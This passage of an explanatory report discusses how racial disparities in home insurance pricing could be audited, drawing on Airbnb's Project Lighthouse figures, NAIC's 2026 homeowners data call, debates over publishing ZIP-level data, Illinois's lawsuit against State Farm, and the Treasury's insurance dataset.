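The percentage-point difference fell by almost half, but the relative difference fell much less because attempts to book became less likely to fail for everyone. In 2021, attempts by guests perceived to be Black were about 46% more likely to fail than attempts by guests perceived to be white (8.6% against 5.9%). In 2023, they were still about 37% more likely to fail (5.2% against 3.8%).

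Airbnb attributes part of the improvement to its own changes, such as letting more guests book without a host's approval. That is plausible because hosts who don't approve each booking have less chance to discriminate. But the company changed several things at once, so the two yearly figures can't show how much each change contributed.

Perceived race suits a study of hosts, who may see a guest's name and react to it. An insurer's pricing formula doesn't use photos, so a pricing audit would usually do better with the race customers report themselves. Project Lighthouse's booking figures don't measure prices, and they leave out people who gave up before clicking "Reserve". An insurer could separate its data as Project Lighthouse does and compare bills, but outsiders would still need a way to check the results.

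### Company losses under a regulator's powers

With data on customers' race, an auditor could see what each group pays but would still need to know whether the company's costs explain the gap. Regulators can demand cost figures, as California's did when it investigated individual insurers' rates.

State regulators are now collecting home insurance data on a much larger scale. Their 2026 data call, a coordinated request to insurers, covers premiums, claims, losses, deductibles, coverage limits and non-renewals for policy years 2018 to 2025, according to NAIC, the regulators' association. It applies to insurers with at least $50,000 in relevant premiums and provides figures down to the ZIP code. About 880 companies were in scope, and more than 700 had passed the first checks by August 12, according to the draft minutes in NAIC's *Homeowners Market Data Call (C) Task Force* (2026).

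With these records, a regulator can compare what a company charged in an area with what it paid out there. Eight years of data make the comparison less sensitive to one bad storm than a single year would. But the figures are area averages, so a regulator can't tell from them whether minority customers pay more than their white neighbors.

Outsiders may not see even the averages, because the data are confidential and regulators were still deciding in August what to include in a public report. Douglas Heller of the Consumer Federation of America asked them to publish all of the data by ZIP code, including comparisons with racial make-up. He pointed out that public mortgage data even cover individual transactions. Lisa Brown of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association warned against a "data dump" without context. Florida's regulator wanted a national report based on state-level figures,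 which would be of little use for comparing neighborhoods.

One proposal is to publish the premium per $1,000 of coverage on the house. This would adjust for differences in house values, but it could create a misleading gap. Suppose an insurer charges a flat $300 plus $5 for every $1,000 of coverage. Insuring a house for $200,000 costs $1,300, or $6.50 per $1,000, while insuring one for $400,000 costs $2,300, or $5.75 per $1,000. An area of $200,000 houses would appear 13% more expensive than an area of $400,000 houses, even though the insurer uses the same pricing rule in both.

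Morris's *Regulating Insurance in the Dark* describes a July 2026 survey of all 56 state and territorial insurance commissioners by Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group. Only 18 offices answered any of its questions. Fourteen said they were taking part in the data call, and five said they supported NAIC publishing ZIP-level data. Guam's commissioner supported publication but said the office lacked the staff to take part. Massachusetts has published much of this information by ZIP code for decades, so publication is possible.

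A company can also refuse to provide the data. Illinois sued State Farm in October 2025 after the insurer declined to provide nationwide ZIP-level figures on its homeowners business for 2018 to 2024, according to Insurance Journal's *Illinois Sues State Farm for Refusal to Release Homeowners’ Insurance Data* (2025). The state's regulator argues that it can examine policies in other states because State Farm is based in Illinois and keeps accessible records there, as Squire Patton Boggs' *Regulatory Alert Illinois Pushes Boundaries in State Farm Lawsuit* explains. If Illinois wins, its regulator could study State Farm's pricing across the country, but the public wouldn't necessarily get access to the records.

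For now, outside researchers have the older ZIP-level dataset that *Redlined* used for its claims figures. The Treasury's Federal Insurance Office released it in January 2025. The Consumer Federation of America says in *Download "Analyses of U.S. Homeowners Insurance Markets, 2018-2022"* (2025) that the Trump administration deleted the accompanying report from the office's website that fall, and the appendix to *Redlined* says the dataset was deleted too. The federation had saved both and put them on its own site.

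The deletion may not have lasted. By May 2026, the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Reports & Notices* page listed the report and its "supporting underlying metrics". Researchers can therefore still get the old figures. Newer figures depend largely on the states, because NAIC ended its data-sharing arrangement with the federal office in late 2024, according to Claims Journal's *Treasury’s FIO Releases ‘Flawed’ Homeowners Insurance Report, Industry Says* (2025).
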